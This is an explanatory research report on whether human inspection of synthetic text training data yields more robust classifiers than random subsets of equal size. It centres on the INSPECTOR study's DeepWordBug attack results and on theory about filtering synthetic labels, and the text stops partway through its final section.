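# Does human inspection of synthetic training data improve model robustness more than random sampling of the same data?

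## What exactly is being compared?

Synthetic data are training examples that a program or a model produces, either by altering existing examples or by writing new ones. Developers use them when real examples are scarce, costly or private, and adding them to a training set is called data augmentation. Some of these examples have garbled text or a label (the answer the model is supposed to learn) that does not fit it, so developers often ask people to inspect them before training. Inspection is slow, and it is worth doing for robustness only if the resulting model is more robust than one trained on the same number of examples chosen at random.

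"Synthetic data" has no settled meaning. *Synthetic Data* (2022), a report commissioned by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, proposed reserving the term for data that a purpose-built model or algorithm generates to solve a data science task, and *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) still uses that definition. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) describes the range the term covers, from the output of generative models to altered copies of existing data. Both kinds are relevant here because they fail in different ways.

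### How synthetic examples are made, and how they go wrong

The simplest methods edit words. Easy Data Augmentation, described in *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. Other methods edit single characters to imitate typing errors. Back-translation rewords a sentence by translating it into another language and back. A language model can also paraphrase directly, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025).

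Text can be generated without an original sentence to modify. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) gave the language model GPT-3 a type of text and a label, such as a movie review with positive sentiment, and collected what it wrote. Some methods target a model's weaknesses. For example, LLM2LLM, which *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) uses for comparison, generates new examples from those the model got wrong. For images, developers rotate, crop or brighten existing ones, or generate new ones with generative adversarial networks, autoencoders or diffusion models, the three families named in *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (2024).

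A cropped photograph of a dog usually still shows a dog, but edits to text change its meaning more easily. One of the 12 practitioners at Apple told Yeh, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Empty Spaces*, that changing the structure while keeping the meaning is "really hard with text". *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A film review labelled "negative" contains the words "ends up being surprisingly dull". A program that deletes words at random turns this into "up being surprisingly" and keeps the label. The one word that made the review negative is gone, and a model trained on the result may learn to treat "surprisingly" as negative. Other edits do no harm. For example, "the movie is beautiful to behold" becomes "the event is beautiful to see", which is odd but still positive.

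With generated text, the label comes first, and errors arise when the language model writes something that doesn't fit it. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that this happens often. Sometimes none of the available labels fits the text. Chung and colleagues read 360 generated texts for each of eight tasks. They judged that about a fifth of the texts for a task with six emotions fit no label or were off topic, compared with under 4% for film reviews. They also found that settings that made the generated text more varied tended to make its labels less accurate.

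### Four things people do under the name of inspection

Human inspection means that people examine synthetic examples and act on what they find. They may remove an example, correct its label, or edit its text to fit the label. They may also accept a whole group of examples after looking at a few of them.

Reports of "human-reviewed" data often combine filtering and editing. The software in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which tests language models that grade other models, lets reviewers accept, edit or reject synthetic items and their score labels. For *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of code with planted errors, three experienced engineers reviewed 1,957 items, rejected 6 and edited 207. Automatic checks had already removed the items that did not run as intended, so there was little left to reject. Both projects were making test material rather than training data, but the figures show that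 calling data "reviewed" gives readers little information about what the reviewers changed.

Group acceptance is the loosest form of inspection, because no person reads most of the examples. INSPECTOR, a tool built by Kang and colleagues, lets a user approve all the texts produced by the same kind of edit at once. In *Backprompting* (2025), which concerns filters for health advice, a person labels only the example at the centre of each cluster of similar texts, and the software copies that label to the rest of the cluster.

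The four actions also differ in what they test. Rejection and group acceptance only choose among examples already in the pool, the full set of synthetic examples. Relabelling and editing add corrected labels or rewritten sentences that no random draw could have produced. If an edited set trains a better model, the improvement may come entirely from what the human wrote, not from which examples they chose. Chung and colleagues tested two of the actions separately. Replacing every wrong label raised accuracy by 14.4 percentage points on their most varied data, while filtering out unsuitable texts gave no consistent gain. This difference is a good reason to check which action a study means. It doesn't show whether human inspection improves robustness, because a stronger classifier stood in for the person who would correct the labels and the tests measured ordinary accuracy.

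### The comparison itself

Let D be the original training data and H the synthetic examples that people kept. Let S be a random subset: examples drawn by chance from the same pool, equal in number to H. A developer trains one model on D plus H and another on D plus S, with the same starting model and the same training settings, and puts both through the same robustness test R, scored so that higher is better. The quantity in question is

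R(D + H) − average of R(D + S),

where the average runs over repeated random draws, since any single draw may be lucky. There is one pool, one subset size and one training recipe. Only the rule of selection differs.

*When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) reports a very similar experiment on news and sentiment classification in four African languages. For each combination of task and language, five automatic rules each selected 64 synthetic examples from a shared pool. Each classifier was then trained on one rule's selection plus the same 64 real examples. No humans selected examples, and the baseline used the first 64 generated rather than a random sample. The design would answer the question if human inspectors replaced one of the rules, a random sample replaced the baseline, and a robustness test were added.

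Two other comparisons look similar but test something else. The first compares a model trained with inspected data to one trained with no added data. If the model with inspected data does better, the benefit may come from having more examples of any kind, and a random subset might have worked as well. In the pose-estimation experiments in *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026), mixing real and synthetic data worked better than using real data alone, but filtering the synthetic data brought no measurable further benefit.

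The other comparison sets the inspected subset against the whole pool. The two training sets then differ in size as well as in selection, and an inspector who throws out bad examples usually throws out some sound ones too. If the whole pool gives better results, its size may be the reason. If the inspected subset does better, that does not show that the inspectors chose better than chance. When a pool does more harm than good, training on less of it will do less harm, however the subset is chosen. Chung and colleagues dealt with this by reporting their filtering results twice, once with the sets at their natural sizes and once with all of them cut to the size of the smallest. A developer who already owns the pool may care more about the whole-pool comparison, even though it does not isolate the effect of the inspectors' judgment.

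### What "robust" means

A robust model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change. This definition is too vague to measure. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) treats robustness as a set of related abilities, where improving one can undermine another. Two of these abilities matter most for this comparison.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews faces distribution shift when it has to sort product reviews. The standard example with images is Waterbirds, a dataset that *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses to explain the problem. The dataset's training photographs mostly show water birds against water and land birds against land. A model can score well on them by relying on the background, but it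 then fails on a water bird in a wood.

Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to small edits chosen to mislead it. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Clasify th3 3motion of th1s s3nt3nc3", which people can read easily but a model may not. The usual measure, which the INSPECTOR study also used, is the attack success rate, the share of attempted edits that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A lower rate is better.

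Neither kind of robustness is easy to measure well. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) found 14 popular pairings of training and test data in which a model scored over 90% on the ordinary test and lost at most three percentage points on the supposedly shifted one, which leaves little room to detect an improvement. They also concluded that researchers had exaggerated the success of adversarial attacks on text.

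General accuracy is a further complication. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted data, yet it loses far more on the way. To separate the two things they define effective robustness as

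ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the standard and the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy tend to reach. The distinction bears directly on inspection. Cleaner labels might lift a model on every test at once, which is welcome, but by this definition it need not count as a gain in robustness.

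A gain against attacks also does not imply a gain under distribution shift. An attack tests small variations of a familiar example, whereas a shift brings in examples from a different source. A model trained on misspelt film reviews may learn to tolerate misspellings, but it won't have learned how people complain about a kettle. Across 204 image models, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts.

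Robustness to attacks and robustness to distribution shift sometimes conflict. In Wang and colleagues' theoretical analysis, training on adversarially altered data can make a model rely more on a misleading cue such as the background, particularly when that cue is easier to pick out than the bird. When the background is only moderately linked to the label, or the bird is easy to recognise, some of these alterations also improve robustness to shift. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, found that adversarial training made their models harder to attack and also raised average performance on field recordings, which differ strongly from the training recordings, by up to 10.5% in relative terms. Yang and colleagues found the two kinds of robustness unrelated in one language model, opposed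 in another and aligned in a third, though their study was small and changed the prompts rather than the training. Because the results are mixed, robustness to shift has to be tested directly rather than inferred from robustness to attacks.

### Three ways the subsets can differ

For example, a program might make 1,000 altered film reviews from labelled originals by deleting words, swapping in synonyms, adding typing errors and inserting neutral emojis. An inspector goes through the altered reviews and keeps 300, and a random draw selects another 300. The two sets are the same size but may differ in three ways.

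People usually have label accuracy in mind, meaning the share of examples whose label is correct. An inspector discards fragments such as "up being surprisingly", while random sampling picks them about as often as they occur in the pool. But the cleaner set may not train a better model. In the experiment by Ha Xuan and colleagues, the selection rule whose labels a judging model rated most accurate did no better than the baseline. Across the eight combinations of task and language, the ranking by label accuracy had on average almost no relation to the ranking by classifier performance. The classifiers were weak and each was trained only once, so the experiment shows at most that the link between label accuracy and classifier performance is loose.

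Composition is the mix of classes, sources and kinds of alteration. A neutral emoji rarely changes what a review means, so the inspector may accept all the emoji reviews as a group and reject most of those with deleted words. The kept set then has a high share of emoji reviews, and perhaps of positive reviews too, if editing changes their meaning less often. One practitioner whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed thought that composition mattered more than the number of examples. The effect of composition can also be mistaken for the effect of the inspector's good judgment. If the inspector happens to keep many reviews with typing errors, and the robustness test also uses typing errors, the model might do well because it trained on more of them, even if the labels in the two sets were equally accurate.

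Difficulty is the easiest difference to overlook. Kang and colleagues noticed that their participants tended to mark only texts they were confident about. A review that calls a film a masterpiece, with one letter out of place, would easily pass inspection. An inspector may leave out a dry, half-admiring review that takes two readings to judge, even though its label is right and such reviews help a model learn the boundary between positive and negative. Chung and colleagues suspected that losing such borderline examples was one reason their filtering did not help. An inspector could also deliberately keep hard cases, which would make the inspected set harder than the random one.

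## What did the direct comparison find?

Only one known experiment directly compares the robustness of models trained on inspected synthetic examples with that of models trained on randomly chosen ones. Kang and colleagues ran it to evaluate their tool INSPECTOR and published it in June 2024 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The models trained on inspected texts were harder to attack on a hate-speech task, but there was almost no difference on film reviews. The paper is mainly about how fast people can inspect text. It describes the robustness test in two paragraphs and a small table, so it leaves out several details that matter here.

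### How INSPECTOR works

INSPECTOR is a web application that lists altered texts next to their labels. The user marks the texts whose labels are right, and only those go into the training set. The tool has shortcuts so the user doesn't have to read every text.

The most popular shortcut was grouping by alteration. A user selects a few texts, and a side panel shows which alterations they share, how many texts with each alteration the user has inspected, and how many of those the user accepted. In the paper's example, the user has accepted 11 of the 14 texts they inspected in a group. The user can then accept the whole group.

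A second panel groups texts by linguistic features of the original sentence, such as a negation or a mention of a place. The reasoning was that alterations are more likely to change the meaning of some sentences than others. For example, deleting "not" from "I do not like stand-up" reverses its meaning. Participants did not find the linguistic groups useful, rating them 1.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.5 for the groups by alteration.

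INSPECTOR also scores each text. GPT-2, an early language model, scores fluency by how predictable the text is, a grammar checker provides another score, and a program called CleanLab estimates whether the label fits. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo predicts the label and explains its prediction, so the user can look for texts where the prediction differs from the label. Participants rated the scores and the predictions 4.3 each.

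### What the participants kept

Kang and colleagues built two pools of altered texts. One held 613 made from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The other held 763 made from the hate-speech part of TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets. They used the same 20 alterations for both. Some replace a word with a synonym or with a broader or narrower term, or change a name, place or number. Others delete, insert or reorder words, expand or contract forms such as "what's", add punctuation, or add and remove neutral emojis. Six of the 20 change single characters inside words, which matters for the robustness test.

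The 15 participants were computer science students, 11 of them doctoral students, and about half had less than a year's machine learning experience. Each participant inspected both pools, one with INSPECTOR and the other with a plain version that had no groups, scores or predictions. They had at most 20 minutes per pool.

With INSPECTOR, participants identified an average of 277 film-review texts with correct labels, compared with 82 with the plain version. For the tweets, the averages were 259 and 63. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.005).

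Accepting 277 texts in 20 minutes works out to one every 4.3 seconds, not counting the texts that participants looked at and rejected. Group acceptance explains much of this speed. Eleven of the 15 participants used it, and they accepted about five groups each on average. One described checking a sample by hand, then accepting the whole group if the alteration had left most of the labels intact. Another ignored the groups "in order to give an unbiased opinion" of each text. "Human inspection" in this study was therefore a mixture of reading, spot checks and accepting the software's suggestions.

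The extra speed did not clearly reduce accuracy. The team measured accuracy by comparing participants' decisions with labels that one author had assigned independently. On film reviews, accuracy was 88% with the plain version and 85.3% with INSPECTOR. On tweets, it was 89.1% and 90.0%. Neither difference is statistically significant. These figures measure agreement with one person, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as hate speech.

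Kang and colleagues do not report the share of correct labels in either pool, so we cannot work out how much cleaner the kept texts were than the pool they came from. Suppose that 70 of every 100 labels in a pool are right, and that an inspector correctly judges 90% of the right labels and 90% of the wrong ones. The inspector then keeps 63 texts with right labels and 3 with wrong ones, which raises label accuracy from 70% to about 95%. If 95 of every 100 labels were right to begin with, the same inspector would raise label accuracy by only about four points. The actual pools could have been like either of these examples.

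### The robustness test

To test robustness, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the language model BERT on the texts each participant had kept. They also fine-tuned BERT on a random sample of as many texts as participants kept on average with INSPECTOR. They then ran 100 attacks on each model with the program DeepWordBug and recorded the attack success rate.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepWordBug, an attack that needs access only to the model's outputs. It first estimates how much each word matters, for example by replacing the word with an unknown token and measuring how much the output changes. It then misspells the most important words, so the model may no longer recognise them. It does this by swapping two neighbouring letters, or by substituting, deleting or inserting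 one, so "Team" may become "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam".

| | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hate speech (TweetEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the pool | 613 | 763 |
| Average number identified, plain version | 82 | 63 |
| Average number identified, INSPECTOR | 277 | 259 |
| Labelling accuracy, plain version | 88% | 89.1% |
| Labelling accuracy, INSPECTOR | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| Attack success rate, random sample | 0.61 | 0.50 |
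| Attack success rate, inspected sets (average) | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Inspected sets that did better than the random sample | 4 of 8 | 7 of 7 |

The paper's headline figure is an improvement in robustness of "up to 32%". This is the relative drop in the success rate on the hate-speech task, which fell from 50% to 34%. The relative drop for film reviews was about 3%.

Kang and colleagues do not say where the random sample came from, though it was presumably the synthetic pool. They also do not make clear whether they trained the models on the original reviews and tweets as well. In one place they write that they fine-tuned BERT on the texts that participants had identified, and in another on "additional data". If they trained the models on only a few hundred synthetic texts, wrong labels would have had more influence than in a training set with thousands of original examples. In that case, a developer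 who adds synthetic data to a large real dataset should expect a smaller effect.

### How much of the difference could be chance?

A success rate from 100 attacks is an estimate, because another 100 texts would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the success rate and n the number of attacks. With n = 100 and p near one half, it comes to about 0.05.

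The film-review difference of 0.02 is well within that margin, so the result is compatible with no effect, a moderate benefit, or a moderate harm.

The hate-speech difference of 0.16 is larger. The 0.34 is an average over seven models, or 700 attacks, so its standard error is about 0.02 if the attacks are independent. The 0.50 appears to come from one model and 100 attacks, so its standard error is 0.05. The difference therefore has a standard error of about 0.053 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.26. The hate-speech result would be fairly solid if the choice of texts to attack were the only source of random variation.

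But there are at least two other sources of luck. A different random sample would have contained different texts, and a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run) would have produced a different model even from the same texts. Kang and colleagues describe one random sample per task and mention neither repeated draws nor seeds. The instructions they published with their code explain how to install and run the interface but don't cover the training.

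Even modest variation of this kind would weaken the result. If success rates had a standard deviation of about 0.06 across draws and training runs, the hate-speech difference would be only about two standard errors, the usual borderline for statistical significance.

Earlier work suggests that a spread of 0.06 is quite possible. Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues published *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* in 2022, and four of the team later worked on INSPECTOR. For the 2022 paper, the team fine-tuned BERT on small augmented datasets and attacked each model with DeepWordBug on 100 inputs. One of their augmentation methods shuffles together sentences from different reviews. Attack success rates for two versions of this method were 0.46 and 0.91 on the same film-review dataset. Some of that gap may be a real effect of the differences between the versions, but robustness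 in small fine-tuned models can still change a great deal with modest changes in training.

Seven wins out of seven is weaker evidence than it looks, because all seven participants' models seem to have been compared with the same random-sample model. If that model happened to be unusually easy to attack, all seven would beat it. If selection made no difference, the eight models would be interchangeable, and the random-sample model would have a 1 in 8 chance of coming last. Under the same assumption, but with a separate random sample for each participant, each participant's model would have an even chance of winning, and the chance of seven wins would be 1 in 128.

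The seven inspected sets also overlapped. Two people who each picked 259 of the 763 texts at random would share about 88. Participants who saw the same scores and accepted some of the same groups probably shared more, so their models were not seven independent trials of human judgment.

The ranking doesn't account for the size of the gap, which carries some information. A random-sample rate of 0.50 would stand out if the seven rates all lay between 0.30 and 0.38, but it would look like another draw from a wide spread if they ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Kang and colleagues give only the average. The hate-speech result is therefore promising, but it depends heavily on a single baseline model that may not have been typical.

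### Other explanations for the hate-speech result

If the hate-speech difference would appear again with new samples and seeds, better labels are the obvious explanation, but there are at least four others. The study did not test any of them, so they are all hypotheses.

#### The kept texts may have resembled the attack

Four of the 20 alterations in the pool make the same letter edits as DeepWordBug, and two more replace letters with neighbouring keys or lookalike characters. If participants readily accepted these groups, the mix of alterations in their sets could explain the result even if their labels were no better.

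Training on an attack's output does help against that attack. Gao and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 DeepWordBug examples and the originals, and its accuracy on DeepWordBug examples rose from about 12% to 62%. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes the software Kang and colleagues used for their attacks, reports a similar experiment on 3,000 SST-2 sentences. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 23% to 45% after long training against it. Both experiments used older kinds of network than BERT, and their misspellings targeted the words that mattered most to the model's prediction, whereas the typing errors in INSPECTOR's pool were random.

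Harel-Canada and colleagues' results count against this explanation. They trained BERT on mixtures of label-preserving alterations, including the same kinds of typing error, and compared it with BERT trained on no altered text. With the altered text, DeepWordBug's success rate rose from 0.40 to 0.42 on Amazon product reviews, from 0.20 to 0.41 on Yelp business reviews, and from 0.25 to 0.50 on film reviews. Exposure to some random typing errors was evidently not enough to protect those models. The experiment is not conclusive, because it did not vary the share of typing errors while holding everything else fixed, and its models started from only ten original examples per class.

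It is also not certain that participants kept more of the misspelt texts. One wrote that texts with a grammar score below 0.92 were "almost always low-quality". Misspellings tend to lower a grammar score, so someone applying that rule would have discarded many misspelt texts. The paper does not include a count of the alterations in each kept set, which would show whether participants kept more or fewer of these texts.

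This explanation also has to account for the film reviews, where the inspected sets had almost no advantage even though the pool contained the same alterations. Perhaps participants were more tolerant of misspelling in tweets, where it is common. The label-accuracy explanation has the same problem. It would explain the difference if the tweet pool had contained more wrong labels, but nobody has reported whether it did.

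#### The models may have favoured one answer

Attack success rates can be misleading when a classifier favors one class. In the extreme case, a model that labels every tweet "not hateful" never changes its answer, so no attack on it can succeed, even though it catches no hateful tweets.

A milder version could have occurred here if participants accepted harmless tweets more readily than hateful ones. Their models would then have trained on an unbalanced set and might have predicted "not hateful" too often. Gao and colleagues found that accuracy under attack can differ greatly between classes. In one test, DeepWordBug cut accuracy on negative texts to 20% but left it at 60% on positive texts.

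Kang and colleagues do not report the models' accuracy on unaltered tweets, which would help to rule this out. Among Harel-Canada and colleagues' sentiment models, accuracy and robustness to attack were weakly negatively correlated (−0.28), so a lower attack success rate can't be taken as a sign that a model has improved overall.

#### The sets differed in size

The random sample matched the average size of the inspected sets, about 259 tweets, but each participant kept a different number. If one participant kept 400, the resulting model's win over the random-sample model might be partly due to the extra data. The paper does not report the individual sizes, so readers cannot check whether the larger sets did better.

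Size differences probably do not explain the average result, however. Extra training data usually helps less as a set grows, so participants who kept few texts would lose more robustness than those who kept many would gain. Uneven sizes would therefore lower the average and hide part of the benefit of inspection. This argument depends on the usual pattern holding, and Harel-Canada and colleagues' review datasets show that more altered text can also make a model easier to attack.

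#### The software may have done much of the selecting

Eight participants said they used gpt-3.5-turbo's predictions to make decisions, and nine said they used the quality scores. One said the tool gave initial results and added, "I'm more acting like a verifier". The inspected sets therefore reflect human judgment combined with a language model's predictions and scores from several programs.

A simple program that kept every text whose label agreed with gpt-3.5-turbo's prediction might have produced an equally robust classifier with almost no human time. The study did not test this. It also does not report robustness results for the sets that participants chose with the plain version, which would come closer to measuring unaided human judgment. Those sets were small, averaging 82 and 63 texts, so each would have needed a random subset of the same size for comparison.

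Kang and colleagues conclude that no single technique, including the language model's predictions, removes the need for human inspection. Their evidence is that different participants relied on different features of the tool. This supports offering users several kinds of help, but it does not show that human involvement made the resulting classifiers more robust, because the researchers never trained a classifier on texts that software alone had selected.

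### One attack and no distribution shift

Even a reliable result for DeepWordBug would be weak evidence about other attacks. When Morris and colleagues trained a model against DeepWordBug, its accuracy under that attack almost doubled. Under TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, accuracy rose only from 2% to 13%. Under another misspelling attack, it barely changed, from 59% to 58%.

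Whether altered text appears to make a model more robust can also depend on which attack is used to test it. On film reviews, Harel-Canada and colleagues' mixture of label-preserving alterations lowered TextFooler's success rate from 0.86 to 0.70 but raised DeepWordBug's from 0.25 to 0.50. Kang and colleagues ran only DeepWordBug, so their results may not hold for other attacks.

The INSPECTOR study did not test distribution shift, so it gives no evidence on whether inspection helps a hate-speech filter cope with new slang, new targets and other platforms. Its hate-speech result supports at most a claim about resistance to misspelling.

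Searches for the paper's title, the tool's name and the topic turn up no replication and no later study that uses INSPECTOR, although a full citation index might list one. The code is public, and repeating the main experiment would require only small pools, a small model and an hour of each participant's time. Repeating the random-sample arm with many draws and seeds would require no new participants.

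## When should checking help, and when should it harm?

People inspect synthetic data mainly to remove wrong labels. If 70% of the labels in a pool are correct, an inspector who accepts 90% of the correctly labelled examples and 30% of the wrongly labelled ones will keep 63 correct and 9 wrong from every 100, so 87.5% of the kept labels are correct. A training set of 500 inspected examples would then have about 62 wrong labels, compared with 150 in a random subset of 500. The inspector would have to judge about 694 examples to find those 500.

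More generally, let p be the share of wrong labels in the pool, φ the chance that the inspector keeps a correctly labelled example, and ψ the chance that the inspector keeps a wrongly labelled one. The label accuracy of the kept set is

φ(1 − p) / (φ(1 − p) + ψp).

Only the ratio of ψ to φ matters here. A stricter inspector who accepts 30% of the correct examples and 10% of the wrong ones ends up with an equally clean set, but has to judge three times as many examples to fill it.

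Whether 88 fewer wrong labels make a better model depends on the amount of training data and on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

### Random errors

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a simple classifier trained on examples that a fallible checker has selected, and described the checker by the same φ and ψ. They proved that, with unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate as long as the pool's share of wrong labels stays below a breakdown point,

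p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The breakdown point is the share of wrong labels in the pool at which half of the kept labels are wrong. Below it, most kept labels are correct, and random errors cancel out given enough data. Above it, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth. For the inspector in the example, ψ/φ is one third, so the breakdown point is 0.75. A random subset has ψ = φ, so its breakdown point is 0.5. A pool with 30% wrong labels is below both, so with unlimited data the inspected set and the random set would each train a perfect classifier.

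In this model, then, inspection helps only because real training sets are finite. We can roughly estimate the benefit for a classifier that learns by averaging its examples. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, each wrong label cancels the contribution of a correct one, so the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2e while the noise stays the same. A set of n examples is then worth (1 − 2e)²n clean ones. The random subset of 500 is worth 80 clean examples and the inspected set about 281. A developer who can generate more data cheaply could instead match the 500 inspected examples with a random subset of about 1,760.

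The benefit is much smaller in a cleaner pool. If 95% of the labels were already correct, the same inspector's 500 examples would be worth 466 clean ones, compared with 405 for the random subset. But training on all of the about 575 examples the inspector had judged would also be worth 466, so inspection would gain nothing over using them all unchecked.

*Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of checker with a limited number of examples per input feature. In that setting, accuracy declines gradually as wrong labels accumulate instead of switching suddenly at the breakdown point, which is closer to what a developer should expect.

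### Errors that follow a pattern

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, point out that Feng and colleagues' theory treats errors as independent noise added to the labels. Errors in synthetic data are often more systematic. A program that deletes words will keep removing the only negative word from negative reviews, and a model can learn that mistake like any other pattern.

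*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) models such errors. Each example is a list of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Each of three labellers is a direction in the same space, and an example is positive if it lies on the side the direction points to and negative otherwise. The generator labels the training data, and the truth labels the test data. The oracle, which represents whoever selects the data, decides which training examples to keep and may itself be wrong. The classifier is trained only on the examples the oracle keeps, not on the oracle's own labels.

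The cosines of the angles between these directions describe how well the labellers agree. The cosine between the generator and the truth is ρ, the one between the oracle and the truth is ρ*, and the one between the oracle and the generator is ρ_g. Two labellers disagree only about examples that fall between their two boundaries, and the share of examples that do so is the angle divided by π. The generator's error rate is therefore

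arccos(ρ) / π.

With ρ = 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees and the generator mislabels about 14% of examples. With ρ = 0, it mislabels half, which is no better than guessing. The same formula with ρ* gives the oracle's error rate.

More data does not correct errors of this kind. A classifier trained on an unlimited random subset learns the generator's boundary exactly, so it has the same 14% error rate. An inspector who removes some of the errors can lower that rate at any sample size.

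How many errors the oracle removes depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose both have a cosine of 0.9 with the truth, so that each mislabels about 14% of examples, and the oracle discards every example whose label it disagrees with. If their errors are in unrelated directions, the cosine between them is 0.81 and they disagree on about 20% of the pool. Discarding those examples lowers the share of wrong labels from 14% to about 5.5%. If their errors are in the same direction, they agree on every label and the oracle discards nothing, even though it is just as accurate as in the first case. An oracle at right angles to both the truth and the generator represents random selection, because its judgements are unrelated to whether a label is correct.

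Feng and colleagues found the same thing when they used language models as checkers. Llama-3 wrote better news summaries than Llama-2 but was worse at selecting which of Llama-2's summaries to train on.

### Easy and hard examples

An oracle can also select by difficulty. In Dohmatob and colleagues' model, an example is easy if it lies far from the oracle's boundary and hard if it lies close to it. They prove that, when the share of data to keep is fixed, keeping the hard examples trains the best classifier if the generator is excellent, while keeping the easy ones is best if the generator is poor. The theorem assumes an excellent oracle, unlimited data, and selection by difficulty alone, without regard to the labels.

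When the generator is poor, keeping only easy examples, those far from the true boundary, can beat random selection. The generator's mistakes lie between its own boundary and the true one, so the easy examples mostly have correct labels. Keeping only these removes errors without anyone checking a label.

With an excellent generator, keeping hard examples may be the best of the difficulty-based rules, but it can beat random selection only when data is limited. If the labels are perfect and the data unlimited, a random subset also trains a perfect classifier.

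Dohmatob and colleagues simulated four such cases, with 100 or 5,000 examples and a strong or a weak generator. In each case they varied the share of examples kept, and compared keeping the hard ones with keeping the same number at random. In three of the four cases, keeping the whole pool gave the lowest error. A small set of hard examples did better than the whole pool only with 5,000 examples and a perfect generator.

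These simulations are weaker evidence against inspection than they appear. With the weak generator, the oracle kept hard examples, which is the wrong choice according to the theorem, so the results don't count against an inspector who keeps easy ones. The favourable case is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear how good the oracle was. A footnote gives the oracle's cosine as 1 with the truth and 0.5 with the generator, but a perfect generator has the same direction as the truth, so the two cosines would have to be equal.

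The switch from easy to hard examples also appeared in experiments on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. A single model both labelled the photographs and chose which to keep. When that model had trained on only 160,000 photographs, keeping the easy examples produced a better classifier. When it had trained on all 1.2 million, keeping the hard ones worked better and came close to training on the true labels. In another experiment, models trained repeatedly on their own labels. Their performance fell over the rounds if they used all the data but held steady if they used only hard, valid examples. Only the labels were synthetic in these experiments. No independent checker took part, so they test whether to keep easy or hard examples better than they test the value of independent checking.

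Two other papers look at selection when many labels are wrong. For data with 20% of the labels flipped at random, *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) proposes training a first classifier on all the data, then discarding the examples it gets wrong. It also shows that training only on examples far from the boundary can work better than training on the full dataset. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) tested two popular methods for selecting the most important training examples for neural networks, and both failed when many labels were wrong.

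The difficulty of the test questions also matters. Dohmatob and colleagues collected published results on AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers use to test language models. A model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen problems scored 56.7% on average, compared with 53.3% for training on the whole pool of 59,000. But on the hardest AIME questions, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 training examples to 64.9% with a million. The two sets of results used different training data, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, they suggest that a small, selected set can be enough for typical cases but too small for the unusual cases that make up robustness tests.

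### When the inputs differ as well

Almost all of this theory is about wrong labels. Dohmatob and colleagues assume in their main results that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so the results do not directly address distribution shift. An appendix gives general error formulas for inputs whose spread and correlations differ between training and test, but the theorem about easy and hard examples does not extend to that case. El Firdoussi and colleagues allowed for one source of shift, a generator that estimates the spread of the real data inaccurately because it has too little of that data. Checking the labels still helped, but the shift lowered accuracy even with checking, and a checker who looks only at labels cannot correct the shift.

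Parakkal Unni and Kaski (2026), in *Human-Machine Collaboration on Generative Meta-Learning*, model an inspector who does change the inputs. A generator produces example x with probability density p_g(x). A person accepts some kinds of example more readily than others, as described by an acceptance function u(x). The accepted examples then have the density

p_a(x) = u(x) · p_g(x) / z,

where z rescales the result so that it adds up to one. Random selection is the case where u is constant, which leaves the generator's distribution as it was. Any other acceptance function changes the composition of the training set, whether or not the inspector intends it to.

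Checking should help when it brings the accepted examples closer to the target, the data the model will be used on, and harm when it moves them further away. Parakkal Unni and Kaski measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as the accepted set under-represents what is common in the target.

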